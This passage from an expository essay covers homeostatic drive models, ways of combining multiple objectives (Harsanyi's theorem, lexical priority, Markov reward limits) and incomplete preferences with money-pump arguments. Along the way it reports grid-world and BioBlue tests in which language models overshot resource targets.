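(D₀ − D₁) + γ(D₁ − D₂) + γ²(D₂ − D₃) + … = D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

The animal can't change D₀, so it does best to make the second bracket small. Without discounting, the intermediate terms cancel, so the total depends only on the first and last states. Eating one unit and then drinking one earns 1.23 in total, and so does drinking first. With γ = 0.9, eating first earns 1.20 and drinking first earns 1.13.

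Keramati and Gutkin conclude that animals need to discount future rewards to keep their bodies stable, but their conclusion depends on defining reward as a change in drive. An agent whose reward at every step was the negative of its drive would have a reason to reduce its drive quickly even without discounting.

### Satiation and anticipation

When the animal is at its set points, another unit of food moves it away from its goal and has a reward of −1. For an agent that maximises the total food and water it has consumed, every unit is worth 1 however much it has had. If food takes slightly less effort to get than water, this agent eats forever and never drinks. Diminishing returns would make it switch between food and water, but it would still never stop consuming. For example, if its utility is the logarithm of its food plus the logarithm of its water, it will tend to balance the two, but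 going from 100 units of food to 101 still adds about 0.01 to its utility.

In experiments that Keramati and Gutkin discuss, thirsty animals learned to peck a green key for water. That key then stopped working, and a yellow key delivered water either to the mouth or directly to the stomach. Animals that received water by mouth switched to the yellow key and slowed down as their thirst faded. Those that received it in the stomach never switched. But when the experimenters varied the share of water delivered by each route, the animals stopped after the same total amount. In the model, the reward comes from an estimate of K based on taste, while the internal state changes by the true K. The same distinction could explain why animals seek out saccharin, which tastes nourishing but contains no calories.

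The model also reproduces some behaviour that a simple thermostat can't. In another experiment, animals received a daily injection of ethanol, which lowers body temperature, after a distinctive cue. Over eight days, the drop in temperature gradually disappeared. On the ninth day the cue came without ethanol, and the animals' temperature rose above normal. Simulated agents learned the same response, because warming up in advance reduces the total deviation from the set point over the following hours. A simple thermostat responds only to the present error, so it would start warming only after the temperature had fallen.

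### Equal needs, conflicting needs and needs without limit

When two deficits are equal, the drive model predicts regular alternation, but the hungry and thirsty mice did not alternate regularly. Richman and colleagues found that the lengths of the mice's runs at one spout fitted a process with about a 6 per cent chance of switching after each choice, or an average run of about 16 choices. Freely moving mice also made long runs with sudden switches.

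A penalty for switching would lengthen the runs. If the animal starts with deficits of 2 in both food and water and eats once, it would then gain 0.82 from drinking and 0.24 from eating again, so it keeps eating if the penalty exceeds 0.59. But an observer could then predict each switch from the animal's needs, whereas the mice switched largely at random. Richman and colleagues instead modelled an internal state that drifts randomly across a landscape whose shape depends on the animal's needs. This model is compatible with measuring need by distance from the set points, but it replaces the rule that the animal always takes the larger reward.

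*Drosophila* flies also alternate between needs. *Behavior choices amongst grooming, feeding and courting in Drosophila show contextual flexibility* describes males that had to divide their time between activities such as cleaning off dust, eating and courting females. The researchers propose that the flies alternate because their actions satisfy competing drives, but also consider other explanations, such as drives that fade at different rates. Genetically similar flies made different choices under the same conditions, so a single drive function with fixed parameters is unlikely to fit them all.

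Sometimes an animal can't reach all of its set points. Suppose the only food is salty, so that each unit reduces the food deficit by one and raises the water deficit by one, and there is nothing to drink. From deficits of 6 and 2, the animal eats twice and stops at 4 and 4, because a third unit would increase its drive from 5.66 to 5.83. This is a sensible compromise unless a water deficit of 4 is fatal, in which case Ashby's bounds would rule it out. Euclidean distance doesn't include those bounds.

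The compromise also depends on the units. If we measure water in units half as large, the water deficit of the animal that can both eat and drink becomes 4, and each drink supplies 2. Eating now reduces its drive by 0.81 and drinking by 0.89, so it drinks first, although nothing about the animal has changed. Choosing the units therefore also sets the weights of the needs. One reasonable choice is to measure each deficit as a fraction of the deficit that would kill the animal. Experimenters can also infer the weights from the animal's choices, but checking them against the brain is harder. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* points out that neural signals of need could represent either the internal state or the drive.

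Similar trade-offs arise in proposals for machines. The *Interoceptive machine framework* (2026) gives an artificial agent "viability variables", such as energy level and temperature, and subtracts a multiple λ of their cost from the task reward. It proposes that success at the task may then be unable to compensate for severe internal instability, but subtraction alone doesn't achieve this. If λ is 2 and the cost is 5, any task reward above 10 compensates for it. To prevent this, the cost would have to grow without limit as the variables neared their bounds, or the agent would have to ignore the task until they were safe.

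Goals without a set point fit the model badly. A dung beetle fleeing with its ball, for example, has no ideal distance from the pile. Giving such a goal a very distant set point creates a new problem. If an agent has a set point of 1,000 for gold and a food deficit of 6, the first piece of gold reduces its drive by about 1, while a unit of food reduces it by about 0.006, so the agent collects gold while it starves. *From homeostasis to resource sharing* (Pihlakas, 2024) uses set points for food and water, and diminishing returns for gold and silver. An agent then also needs a rule for trading one kind of goal against the other.

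### Tests on AI systems

Pihlakas built these goals into small grid worlds with 25 squares to move on. The environment penalised an agent for having too little food or water and also for having too much. He trained three standard reinforcement learning algorithms, each in three configurations, for about a million steps per trial. He also tested the language model GPT-4o-mini, for which he could afford only one trial per task, with 400 steps of practice and 400 of testing. A set of hand-written rules gave an approximate upper limit. These are average scores on maps that changed between episodes:

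| Task | Random moves | Best trained algorithm | GPT-4o-mini | Hand-written rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food, no upper limit | 0.85 | 19.88 | 19.95 | 19.90 |
| Food with a set point | −90.75 | −90.68 | −92.75 | 8.20 |
| Food and water with set points | −181.76 | −182.10 | −185.50 | 16.12 |
| The same, plus gold and silver | −176.47 | −173.47 | −167.60 | 16.82 |

The best algorithm and the language model matched the rules when more food was always better, but did about as badly as random moves when an agent could have too much. Both found the food in the first task, so trouble finding it can't explain their poor results in the second.

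Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025), in *BioBlue*, removed the map. At each of 100 steps, a language model received its current levels, its past choices and a separate reward for each objective, and replied with the amounts to consume. Random changes also raised or lowered the levels. The researchers ran each task ten times per model, using Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini.

Both models mostly kept a single variable near its target. With two independent variables, each with a target of 100, both models sometimes drove one of them far too high. In one run, GPT-4o mini kept both variables within 10 of their targets for the first 40 or so steps, then consumed too much of the second resource and finished with that variable 227 above its target. In another run, it raised its consumption of the second resource by 5 at a time, from 15 to 325 with a few interruptions, and finished with that variable 10,978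 above its target. It could still regulate a variable, since it kept the first within about 10 of its target during the same run.

In another task, which had no set points, the models could harvest ten units per step, divided between two resources. Both had diminishing returns, so an equal split was best. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku put all ten units into the first resource from the eleventh step on and ended with 1,076 of the first and 154 of the second. Telling the models that balance was beneficial helped, but in one run with this hint, GPT-4o mini still ended with 125 of one and 1,105 of the other.

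These examples show that the failures happen, but not how often, because Pihlakas and Kuriakose selected them and did not report overall rates. Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta, in *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, add that some runs succeeded to the end and that models rarely recovered once they started to fail. Both models date from 2024, and the results may not apply to current models, which are far more capable.

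The researchers suggest several explanations, including that training may have given the models a tendency to maximise, or that the models may have copied the pattern of their own recent choices. Copying seems the better explanation for the run that reached 10,978, since a tendency to maximise would not explain why consumption rose in steps of exactly 5. Pihlakas and Kuriakose note that the models did not strictly need the history to do the task. Repeating the task without it would help distinguish between these explanations, because a model given only its current levels has no earlier choices to copy.

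## Combining several objectives into one

The simplest way to combine objectives such as food and gold is to give each one a fixed weight and add up the weighted scores. If a unit of food has a weight of 10 and a piece of gold a weight of 1, the agent gives up a unit of food only for more than ten pieces of gold. The weighted sum is a single utility function, so any model of an agent with a single utility function also covers this agent.

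As long as all the weights are positive, the option with the highest weighted sum is Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other available option is better on one objective and at least as good on all the others. This is a weak guarantee, because an option with the best possible score on one objective and the worst possible score on another can also be Pareto-optimal.

### Harsanyi's theorem

Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, gave conditions under which a weighted sum is the only possible rule. He wanted to combine the preferences of the people in a society, but the mathematics is the same for the objectives of a single agent. There are three premises:

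- Each objective, taken alone, ranks lotteries in a way that satisfies von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms. It therefore has a utility function, v₁ for the first objective, v₂ for the second, and so on.
- The agent's overall preference also satisfies the axioms, so it has a utility function V.
- If two lotteries are equally good on every objective, they are equally good overall. This premise is called Pareto indifference.

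It follows that

V = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + c

for some weights w₁, w₂, … and a constant c, and the weights are the same for every option.

An example shows why the utilities are added. Suppose a mouse's food objective has a utility of 1 if the mouse gets food and 0 otherwise, and likewise for water. Overall, getting neither is worth 0, food alone 3 and water alone 2. A coin toss between food alone and water alone is then worth 2.5. A coin toss between getting both and getting neither also gives the mouse a 50 per cent chance of food and a 50 per cent chance of water, so the two tosses are equally good on each objective. By Pareto indifference, the second toss must also be worth 2.5 overall. Since getting neither is worth 0, getting both must be worth 5, which is 3 + 2.

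The theorem doesn't determine the weights. They depend on the units of each utility function, and they can be zero or negative. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, allows negative weights so that a society can go against the wishes of a sociopath when everyone else is indifferent. To make every weight positive, one can add the condition that an option is better overall if it is better on one objective and at least as good on the rest.

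### Testing the premises

Pareto indifference fails when objectives depend on each other. If the mouse will die unless it gets both food and water, it should greatly prefer the toss between both and neither to the toss between food alone and water alone, because it has a half chance of surviving the first and no chance of surviving the second.

One could reply that food and water were the wrong objectives, and that the mouse's real objective is to survive. The theorem would then still apply, but it would be less useful, because someone must first find objectives that contribute separately to the total.

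Keramati and Gutkin's drive model fails the same test if drive is Euclidean distance. Suppose a coin toss leaves an animal with deficits of either 0 in both food and water or 2 in both. Its drive is 0 or 2.83, an average of 1.41. If a second toss instead leaves a deficit of 2 in one need and 0 in the other, the drive is 2 either way. Each need faces the same risk in both tosses, but the animal prefers the first because its average drive is lower. If drive is the sum of squared deficits, both tosses average 4, and the premise holds.

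The second premise applies the axiom of independence to the overall preference. Suppose a parent has one ticket for two equally deserving children. Giving it to either child is equally good, so by independence a coin toss between them is no better. Many parents would toss the coin anyway, because it gives both children a chance. The economist Peter Diamond raised this kind of objection to Harsanyi in 1967. It has some force for people, who can be treated unfairly, but less for the objectives of one agent, such as a mouse's thirst and hunger, which have no claim to a fair chance.

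The first premise may not hold, because an objective may leave some options unranked. The overall preference may also be incomplete if the agent cannot weigh one objective against another, and then the theorem does not apply.

Harsanyi used his result to defend utilitarianism, the view that the best action is the one that produces the most total well-being. *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* explains the "standard objection" that the utility numbers may have no connection to well-being. They represent how a person chooses between lotteries, and a cautious person isn't necessarily happier than a bold one. This is a serious problem for the ethical argument, but it matters much less for a model of one agent, whose utility function only has to represent its preferences.

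Another objection is that adding up utilities takes no account of how equally they are distributed. *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, an essay on combining people's values in an AI system, replies that intuitions about sharing goods are not a reliable guide to sharing utility. For example, if each person's utility is the square root of her income, dividing 200 equally between two people gives a total utility of 10 + 10 = 20, while giving it all to one of them gives 14.1, so maximising the sum already favours equal incomes. But this reply won't satisfy someone who wants utility itself to be shared more equally.

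### What fixed weights miss

Suppose an agent has three options, which score (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4) on two objectives. All three are Pareto-optimal. If the objectives have weights w and 1 − w, the weighted sums are w, 1 − w and 0.4. Since w and 1 − w can't both be below 0.5, at least one of the first two options always beats the third. A rule that maximises the lower of the two scores chooses the third option, because its lower score is 0.4 and the others' is 0.

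If the compromise were (0.6, 0.6), any w between 0.4 and 0.6 would select it, because it lies beyond the straight line between the extremes, while (0.4, 0.4) falls short of that line. Linear weights can't select solutions where the boundary of the possible scores curves inwards, which Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) call a well-known limitation in *Scalar reward is not enough*.

If the agent can toss a coin to choose between the two extremes, its expected score is (0.5, 0.5), which is better on both objectives than the compromise's (0.4, 0.4). *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) shows that if an agent can choose its policy at random, every Pareto-optimal policy maximises a weighted sum of the objectives for some fixed weights.

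However, that view is based on the options as they stand before the toss. Afterwards, the agent has either (1, 0) or (0, 1), so its worse score is 0. Whether it is right to compare the options before or after the toss depends on what the scores represent. If the agent makes the choice a hundred times and its gains add up, tossing a coin each time will give it about 50 on each objective, while compromising will give it only 40. If it chooses once, and a score of 0 on either objective is fatal, it can survive only by compromising.

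A weighted sum can also select the compromise if the agent first rescales the scores. If it takes their square roots, the compromise is worth 0.63 + 0.63 = 1.26 and each extreme is worth 1. This is reasonable if the scores are amounts of food and water. But if they are von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, the rescaled numbers no longer represent the same preferences between gambles.

### Strict priorities and limits

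Under lexical priority, an agent chooses by its most important objective and uses the next one only to break ties. A delivery robot that puts safety first and speed second will choose a ten-hour route with a 99.1 per cent chance of avoiding an accident over a one-hour route with a 99.0 per cent chance. If every route carries a slightly different risk, speed never affects the robot's choice.

If an agent puts safety ahead of any gain in speed, no single utility function can represent its preferences over all lotteries, because they violate continuity. For example, the agent prefers a fast, safe delivery to a slow, safe one, and prefers either to an accident. Continuity requires some gamble between the fast delivery and the accident to be exactly as good as the slow delivery. But the gamble is worse than the slow delivery if it carries any chance of an accident, and better if it carries none.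 In 1953, Melvin Hausner dropped the continuity axiom and represented such preferences with a list of numbers instead of a single number.

A small weight on the less important objective can approximate lexical priority. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) uses this approach to train AI agents that search for information. The reward is the quality of the agent's final answer plus 0.25 times its progress in finding relevant material, with both scored from 0 to 1. A perfect answer therefore gets a higher reward than a worthless one, however good the search was in either case. But search progress can outweigh a difference in answer quality of less than 0.25. For example, an answer of quality 0.5 after a perfect search gets a reward of 0.75, while an answer of quality 0.7 after a useless search gets only 0.7.

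Hard limits cause a different problem. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* shows that maximising one reward while keeping the expected value of another above a limit can violate independence as well as continuity. For example, suppose a taxi should be as fast as possible without using more energy, on average, than its battery supplies. It has three options:

| Option | Speed score | Energy left over |
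|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | 3 | −1 |
| C | 0 | 1 |

A is better than B because B breaks the limit. But a coin toss between B and C stays within the limit on average and has an expected speed score of 1.5, compared with 0.5 for a toss between A and C. Mixing each option with C therefore reverses their order, which violates the independence axiom.

### Objectives with different discount rates

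When an agent makes a series of choices, a weighted sum that looks reasonable at the start can defeat itself. Pitis gives the example of someone who chooses each day between work and play. A day of play is worth 0.5, with a discount factor of 0.5, so play tomorrow counts half as much as play today. A day of work is worth only 0.3, but its discount factor is 0.9. If both objectives have a weight of 1, four possible plans have these values:

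| Plan | Value today |
|---|---|
| Play every day | 1.00 |
| Work every day | 3.00 |
| Play today, then work every day | 3.20 |
| Play today and tomorrow, then work every day | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and start work tomorrow. But the next day, the person faces the same table and puts off work again. She ends up playing every day, which is the worst of the four plans.

The agent abandons her plan because she resets the weights each morning. Today, she gives tomorrow's work a weight of 0.9 and tomorrow's play a weight of 0.5. If she kept those weights the next day, working every day would be worth 2.70 and playing once more before starting work would be worth 2.68, so she would stick to her plan. Each further day multiplies the ratio of work's weight to play's by 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, so weights that start equal reach a ratio of about 5.8 to 1 after three days.

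Pitis proved that no fixed reward for each state and action can reproduce this pattern in general. His theorem adds one main premise to Harsanyi's, dynamic consistency, which requires an agent's preferences today about tomorrow's choices to match the preferences it will have tomorrow. If two plans are equally good for play but differ for work, the overall preference between them must use work's discount factor, 0.9. If they differ only for play, it must use play's discount factor, 0.5, so no single discount factor fits both cases.

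The solution is to let the reward depend on the past. Pitis adds one number per objective to the state to record how that objective's weight has changed. When the discount factors are constant, as in this example, adding a clock to the state would be enough.

This makes the person consistent, but after ten days the weights are about 357 to 1, so her first day's preferences have almost eliminated play from the rest of her life. Pitis therefore suggests moving the weights partway back towards their starting values at each step. In one of his examples, the person gradually comes to value an occasional day of play. With a correction of 5 per cent per step, she plays once, works for 23 days and then plays every tenth day. Judged by her first day's preferences, this is worth 3.163, compared with a maximum of 3.200.

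### Is one reward enough?

*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) proposed that the abilities we associate with intelligence arise from maximising reward in a complex environment. For example, a squirrel that minimises its hunger has to recognise good nuts, remember where it hid them and mislead other squirrels about where they are. In their view, this also applies to agents with multiple objectives, because a single reward "can represent weighted combinations of objectives".

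Vamplew and colleagues replied that this leaves out some ways of combining objectives, such as lexical priority and inward-curving trade-offs. Silver and colleagues had described multi-objective learning as a specialised problem whose solutions may not generalise. Vamplew and colleagues argued that a single reward is instead the special case, in which the number of rewards is one, so methods for several rewards also work for one.

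They also argued from biology. Animals must respond to pain at once, but hunger can wait for hours or days, and brain activity that tracks the value of food increases when an animal is hungry. They concluded that no single objective accounts for these differences. This evidence is weaker than their mathematical argument. In the drive model, a single reward makes water worth more to a thirsty animal because the animal's needs are part of the state. A value that changes with context therefore doesn't require several rewards, though different discount rates would require at least some memory.

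The two groups were partly arguing about different claims. In a footnote, Silver and colleagues distinguish their proposal from the reward hypothesis, which holds that every goal can be written as a reward. Their proposal concerns the abilities that arise from pursuing any one such goal. A squirrel could learn to remember and deceive by maximising a simple reward even if some other goal could not be written as a reward. The limits of weighted sums therefore count against the reward hypothesis but don't refute the proposal about intelligence.

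Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, tested the reward hypothesis for Markov rewards, which depend only on the most recent step. They found tasks that no such reward can express, including "always move in the same direction" on a grid. A simpler case has the same structure as another of their examples. An agent passes through two rooms, each with a red and a blue button, and must press red in one room and blue in the other. A Markov reward that makes both red–blue and blue–red optimal must make the two buttons equally good in each room, which makes red–red and blue–blue optimal too.

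Abel and colleagues developed an efficient method that takes a set of acceptable policies and either finds a reward that expresses it or shows that none exists. They applied it to random sets in small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, no reward could express some of the sets, and the share of inexpressible sets grew as the acceptable policies became less alike.

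The two-room case violates the fifth axiom of *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, which requires that adding the same first step to two possible futures never reverses which one is preferred. The first step reverses the preference here because red is the right choice in the second room only after blue in the first. If the state records the first button pressed, a reward of 1 for pressing the other one solves the problem. The other four axioms alone guarantee a reward for every step, equal to the resulting change in utility, but the agent may need its whole history to calculate it.

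Several rewards together can also express the task. One reward counts red presses, another counts blue presses, and a policy is acceptable if it scores at least 1 on both. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that several Markov rewards can pick out any set of deterministic policies (those that never choose at random).

In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) asked when a single Markov reward can replace several. They required the single reward to rank all policies in the same order as the rule for combining the several rewards, and proved that this is possible only if that rule ranks policies by a fixed weighted sum of their scores. A single Markov reward therefore cannot reproduce maximising the worst score, lexical priority or hard limits, except in trivial cases, such as when the same objective always has the worst score.

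This standard is strict. If the reward only has to make one chosen policy optimal, and that policy is deterministic and depends only on the current state, a suitable Markov reward always exists. One can reward the agent for following the policy, much as in Shah's recipe. Skalse and Abate defend the stricter standard by arguing that training seldom finds the best policy, so the reward must also rank the imperfect ones correctly. That is a good reason when someone is designing a reward for training, but it has less force when an observer only wants to describe an agent that already behaves optimally.

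They also considered goals such as always being *able* to return to the starting point. A Markov reward can express this in one known environment by penalising every state from which there is no way back. But those states differ between environments, so no single reward works in all of them.

The theorems imply two kinds of exception to the reward hypothesis. A single numerical reward can represent the two-room task and the different discount rates, but only if it has memory. Lexical priority and the worst-score rule violate the expected-utility axioms, so no single numerical reward can represent them, even with memory. Anyone who thinks those rules are sometimes rational has to reject the hypothesis.

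Vamplew and colleagues give another reason to keep objectives separate, which holds even when a weighted sum exists. If a self-driving car scores travel time, energy and harm separately, then after an accident people can examine and change the trade-off it made, which a single total would conceal.

### Parties with different beliefs

Harsanyi's theorem tacitly assumes that all the objectives are evaluated with the same probabilities. This assumption is natural for one agent with one set of beliefs, but not for a machine that serves two people who disagree about the facts. Critch proved that if such a machine follows a Pareto-optimal policy, the weights on the two people's utilities must change with what it observes. At each point, a person's weight is her starting weight multiplied by the probability she gave to the observations so far.

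Suppose two people start with equal weights. One gives an event a probability of 0.8, the other gives it 0.2, and the event occurs. Their weights become 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 and 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, a ratio of 4 to 1. After a second such event, the ratio is 16 to 1. If both people had given the same probabilities, the ratio would have stayed the same, and the rule would reduce to Harsanyi's fixed weights.

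The calculation resembles the way in which evidence changes the odds between two hypotheses, except that here the better predictor gains influence over what the machine tries to achieve. (Critch suggests that a person who weighed rival moral outlooks like this might feel that she was discovering moral truths by observing the world.)

In Critch's example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Alice is 90 per cent sure that the cake will look red to the robot's sensors, and Bob is 90 per cent sure that it will look green. They could agree that Alice gets the whole cake if it looks red and Bob gets it if it looks green. Each then expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, which is more than the 20 from an equal split.

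No fixed weights lead to an agreement this good for both. If Alice's weight is between ⅓ and ⅔ of the total, the robot splits the cake whatever the colour. Outside that range, it always gives the whole cake to the same person. Under Critch's rule, equal weights become 9 to 1 in Alice's favour if the cake is red, and 9 to 1 against her if it is green.

The agreement is in effect a bet. Critch assumes that Alice and Bob know each other's beliefs and still disagree, so neither has a reason to refuse. But they can't both be right about the colour. If red and green are in fact equally likely, each can expect only 15, and both would have done better to split the cake. Pitis similarly warns that such bargains give poor results when the machine has better information than the people it serves, and recommends trying to reconcile their beliefs first.

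## Leaving several objectives uncombined

A weighted sum needs an exchange rate between the objectives, and an agent may not have one. Its preferences are then incomplete. For some pairs of options, it neither prefers one option to the other nor finds them equally good. The agent has a preferential gap between two such options.

An observer can't tell from a single choice whether an agent is indifferent between two options or has a gap between them, because the agent might pick at random in either case. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley distinguishes the two cases by making one option slightly better. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of ten dollar bills will take either, but she will take the one with an extra dollar if we add it. If she can't rank a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album, adding a dollar to the egg may not settle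 her choice, even though she prefers the egg with the dollar to the egg alone.

The test also distinguishes a gap from uncertainty about value. If she were unsure what the album was worth to her and judged it by its expected value, the egg and the album could tie, but one more dollar would break the tie.

### A set of utility functions

In 1962, the economist Robert Aumann showed that an agent with gaps can still have a utility function that agrees with every preference it does have. But the function also gives numbers to the unranked options, so it adds rankings that the agent lacks. Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok avoided this in 2004 by using a whole set of functions, U:

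A is at least as good as B if and only if E[u(A)] ≥ E[u(B)] for every u in U.

If some functions in U favour A and others favour B, the agent has a gap between A and B. If U contains only one function, the representation reduces to von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem. Nau's *The shape of incomplete preferences* drops completeness from a theory that derives both probabilities and utilities from an agent's preferences. The result is a convex set of expected utilities, which means that any mixture of two members is also in the set.

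For example, suppose a mouse values an option at w × food + (1 − w) × water, and U contains the functions for every w from 0.4 to 0.6. The functions disagree about whether one unit of food is better than one unit of water, and they still disagree if the food is increased to 1.1 units. Every function ranks the food higher only when there are more than 1.5 units of it. Harsanyi's fixed weights correspond to a range containing a single w. If that w is 0.5, any amount of food above one unit is better than the unit of water.

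An agent with a set of functions may also choose a compromise that fixed weights never select, such as (0.4, 0.4) when the extremes score (1, 0) and (0, 1). If w ranges from 0.3 to 0.7, each extreme is worth only 0.3 under some function in the set, while the compromise is worth 0.4 under all of them. The agent therefore prefers neither extreme to the compromise and may choose the compromise. It would still prefer a coin toss between the extremes, which is worth 0.5 under every function.

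Gaps can be confusing when the options are gambles. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two closed boxes holds the egg and which holds the album, and someone then adds a dollar to the left box. The left box now gives the woman an even chance of the egg or the album, plus a dollar, and the right box gives her the same chances without the dollar. Francis and Gustafsson argue in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* (2025) that she should prefer the left box, even though she has a gap between the contents of the two boxes however the coin landed, and so might think she can reasonably take either. Every function in the set gives the left box a higher expected utility, which supports their conclusion.

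### Committees with vetoes

*Why Subagents?* (2019), by the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth, models an agent as a committee of subagents, which are parts of the agent with their own utility functions. Any subagent can veto a change that makes things worse by its own function.

Wentworth's example is a committee choosing a pizza. One member wants pepperoni and the other wants mushrooms, so plain cheese scores (0, 0), pepperoni (1, 0), mushroom (0, 1) and a pizza with both (1, 1). The committee will swap plain cheese for any of the others, but if it has pepperoni or mushroom, it won't swap one for the other. He argued that a large enough committee can represent any preferences over a finite number of options, as long as they contain no cycles. The minimum number of members is the "order dimension" of the preferences, which is 2 for the pizzas.

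Keeping the current option is an extra rule that a gap doesn't imply. The woman with the egg and the album could instead pick at random. For the hungry and thirsty mice, the veto rule predicts the wrong behavior. If hunger could veto any move away from the food spout, a mouse would stay there until it was full, but the mice switched sooner.

Wentworth's main example is a financial market. Suppose one trader always keeps 80 per cent of her wealth in gold and another keeps 20 per cent. If each has 100, together they hold 100 in gold. If past price movements have left the first with 150 and the second with 50, they hold 130 in gold, although their total wealth is the same and current prices may be too. The distribution of wealth is a hidden state that depends on the market's history. The market has no preference between the two distributions, because the trader who would lose wealth would veto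 a move from either one to the other. So the market has no single utility function, even though each trader may have one and nobody can exploit them.

One could also treat the hidden state as part of the outcome. Wentworth does this for a traveller who prefers New York to Boston if she came from Washington, and Boston to New York if she came from Philadelphia. He splits New York into two states, one for each route. This removes the apparent inconsistency but creates a new gap, since the traveller can never swap one version of New York for the other.

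### The money pump

A money pump is a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that leaves it worse off by its own standards. In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), Johan Gustafsson uses money pumps to argue that rational agents satisfy the axioms of expected utility. The classic example is an agent with cyclic preferences, such as someone who pays for three swaps of fruit and ends up with the banana she started with.

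The pump against incomplete preferences, which the philosopher Ruth Chang suggested in 1997, has two swaps. A woman has the egg and can swap it for the album. If she does, she can then swap the album for the egg minus a dollar. The argument has four premises:

- She prefers the egg to the egg minus a dollar, and has a gap between the album and each of them.
- When she has a gap between two options, she may choose either.
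- She knows in advance which swaps she will be offered.
- What she may choose at the second swap depends only on what she can still get, and not on what she gave up earlier.

She may therefore make both swaps and end up a dollar short, when she could have kept the egg and the dollar. If she tosses a coin at each swap, this happens a quarter of the time, so she loses 25 cents per series on average.

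Her preferences allow this loss but don't require it, whereas the woman with cyclic preferences makes each swap because she prefers what she gets. Thornley uses this difference to reject the fourth premise. He proposes that an agent should never choose an option it likes less than one it has already turned down. A woman who follows this rule can swap the egg for the album, but she must then refuse the egg minus a dollar. Refusing doesn't make her worse off by her own standards, since she doesn't prefer the egg minus a dollar to the album.

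The rule never makes her choose against her preferences, provided that they are transitive and that she knows the coming offers and can reason backwards from them. Suppose she gave up A and now has to choose between B and C. The rule could force the worse choice only if she preferred B to C but the rule excluded B for being worse than A. By transitivity, C would then be worse than A too, so she would have foreseen that giving up A could only lead to something worse, and would have kept it. If the offers take her by surprise, everything left may be worse than something she turned down, and the rule then excludes every option.

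Gustafsson replies by defending the fourth premise. He assumes that the rationality of a choice depends only on the parts of the decision tree that the agent can still reach. This has some appeal, since two women who both have the album and the same offer seem to be in the same position, even if one of them used to own the egg. Thornley argues that AI researchers want to predict that advanced AI systems will have complete preferences, and a principle of rationality supports this prediction only if the systems will follow it. An agent that can avoid the loss by remembering what it turned down has a reason to remember. Thornley adds that Gustafsson's money pumps for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume completeness, so they don't work against an agent with gaps in its preferences.

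Choosing by history has drawbacks, though. The agent's state has to include a record of what it has turned down, and ten earlier offers can produce up to 2¹⁰ = 1,024 different records. An observer who sees only the current offer can't predict the choice. An agent that loses its memory becomes exploitable again. As the record grows, the agent also has fewer free choices. For example, after giving up the egg, the woman always keeps the album when someone offers her the egg minus a dollar, so on that pair she behaves as if she had a preference.

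Petersen studied this last problem in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023). His agent looks ahead, discards plans that are worse than other available plans, and uses its history only to break ties among the rest. He proved that it never knowingly ends up with something worse than it could have had, even when chance affects the outcome. He used the term trammelling for an agent gradually coming to act as if its preferences were complete, and he thinks this doesn't happen if the agent knows the whole decision tree. For example, suppose a mule can't rank a bale of hay against a bucket of water, each five metres away. Once it starts walking, we can predict which it will reach, but its choice of direction was still arbitrary.

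Some trammelling occurs when new options appear unexpectedly, but Petersen proved a limit to it. Suppose the options fall into classes, such as kinds of food and kinds of drink, and each option is comparable only to others in its own class. The agent is then sure to choose arbitrarily among at least as many options as there are classes.

In a comment, Wentworth objected that this "just frontloads all the trammelling". An agent that picks a plan at the start and keeps to it acts from then on as if its preferences were complete. He has a point if we care about the agent's later behaviour. If the mule chose the hay at random but then resisted a farmer who wanted it to drink, the randomness of the choice would make little difference to the farmer.

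### Contracts between subagents

Wentworth had changed his mind about incomplete preferences by then. Nate Soares, another alignment researcher, had persuaded him that traders in a market can do better by making contracts (Soares wrote up their conversation as *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets*). Wentworth and David Lorell gave a general version of the argument in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), again using pizza. Two friends, David and John, can each veto a change of topping, and their utilities include these:

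| Topping | David | John |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |

Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But John vetoes a change from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes a change from anchovy to pepperoni. In a simplified case, the friends start with mushroom a quarter of the time and with anchovy otherwise. They then get one offer, which is anchovy if they have mushroom and pepperoni if they have anchovy. Before they know which pizza they will start with, they can agree to give up some of their vetoes:

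| Agreement | Final topping | David's expected utility | John's expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% mushroom, 75% anchovy | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| Both give up their vetoes | 25% anchovy, 75% pepperoni | 2.25 | 2.50 |
| John gives up his veto, David gives up his with probability ⅓ | 75% anchovy, 25% pepperoni | 2.75 | 1.50 |

David would reject the second agreement, but both friends gain from the third, which replaces mushroom with pepperoni and leaves the chance of anchovy unchanged. Wentworth and Lorell argue that a contract of this kind is possible whenever an agent prefers B to A and has a gap between C and each of those two. The small-improvement test reveals this pattern, with the egg as A, the egg plus a dollar as B and the album as C. If no such trio exists, the options fall into ranked groups and a single utility function represents the preferences. Wentworth and Lorell conclude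 that an agent with gaps has an incentive to complete its preferences.

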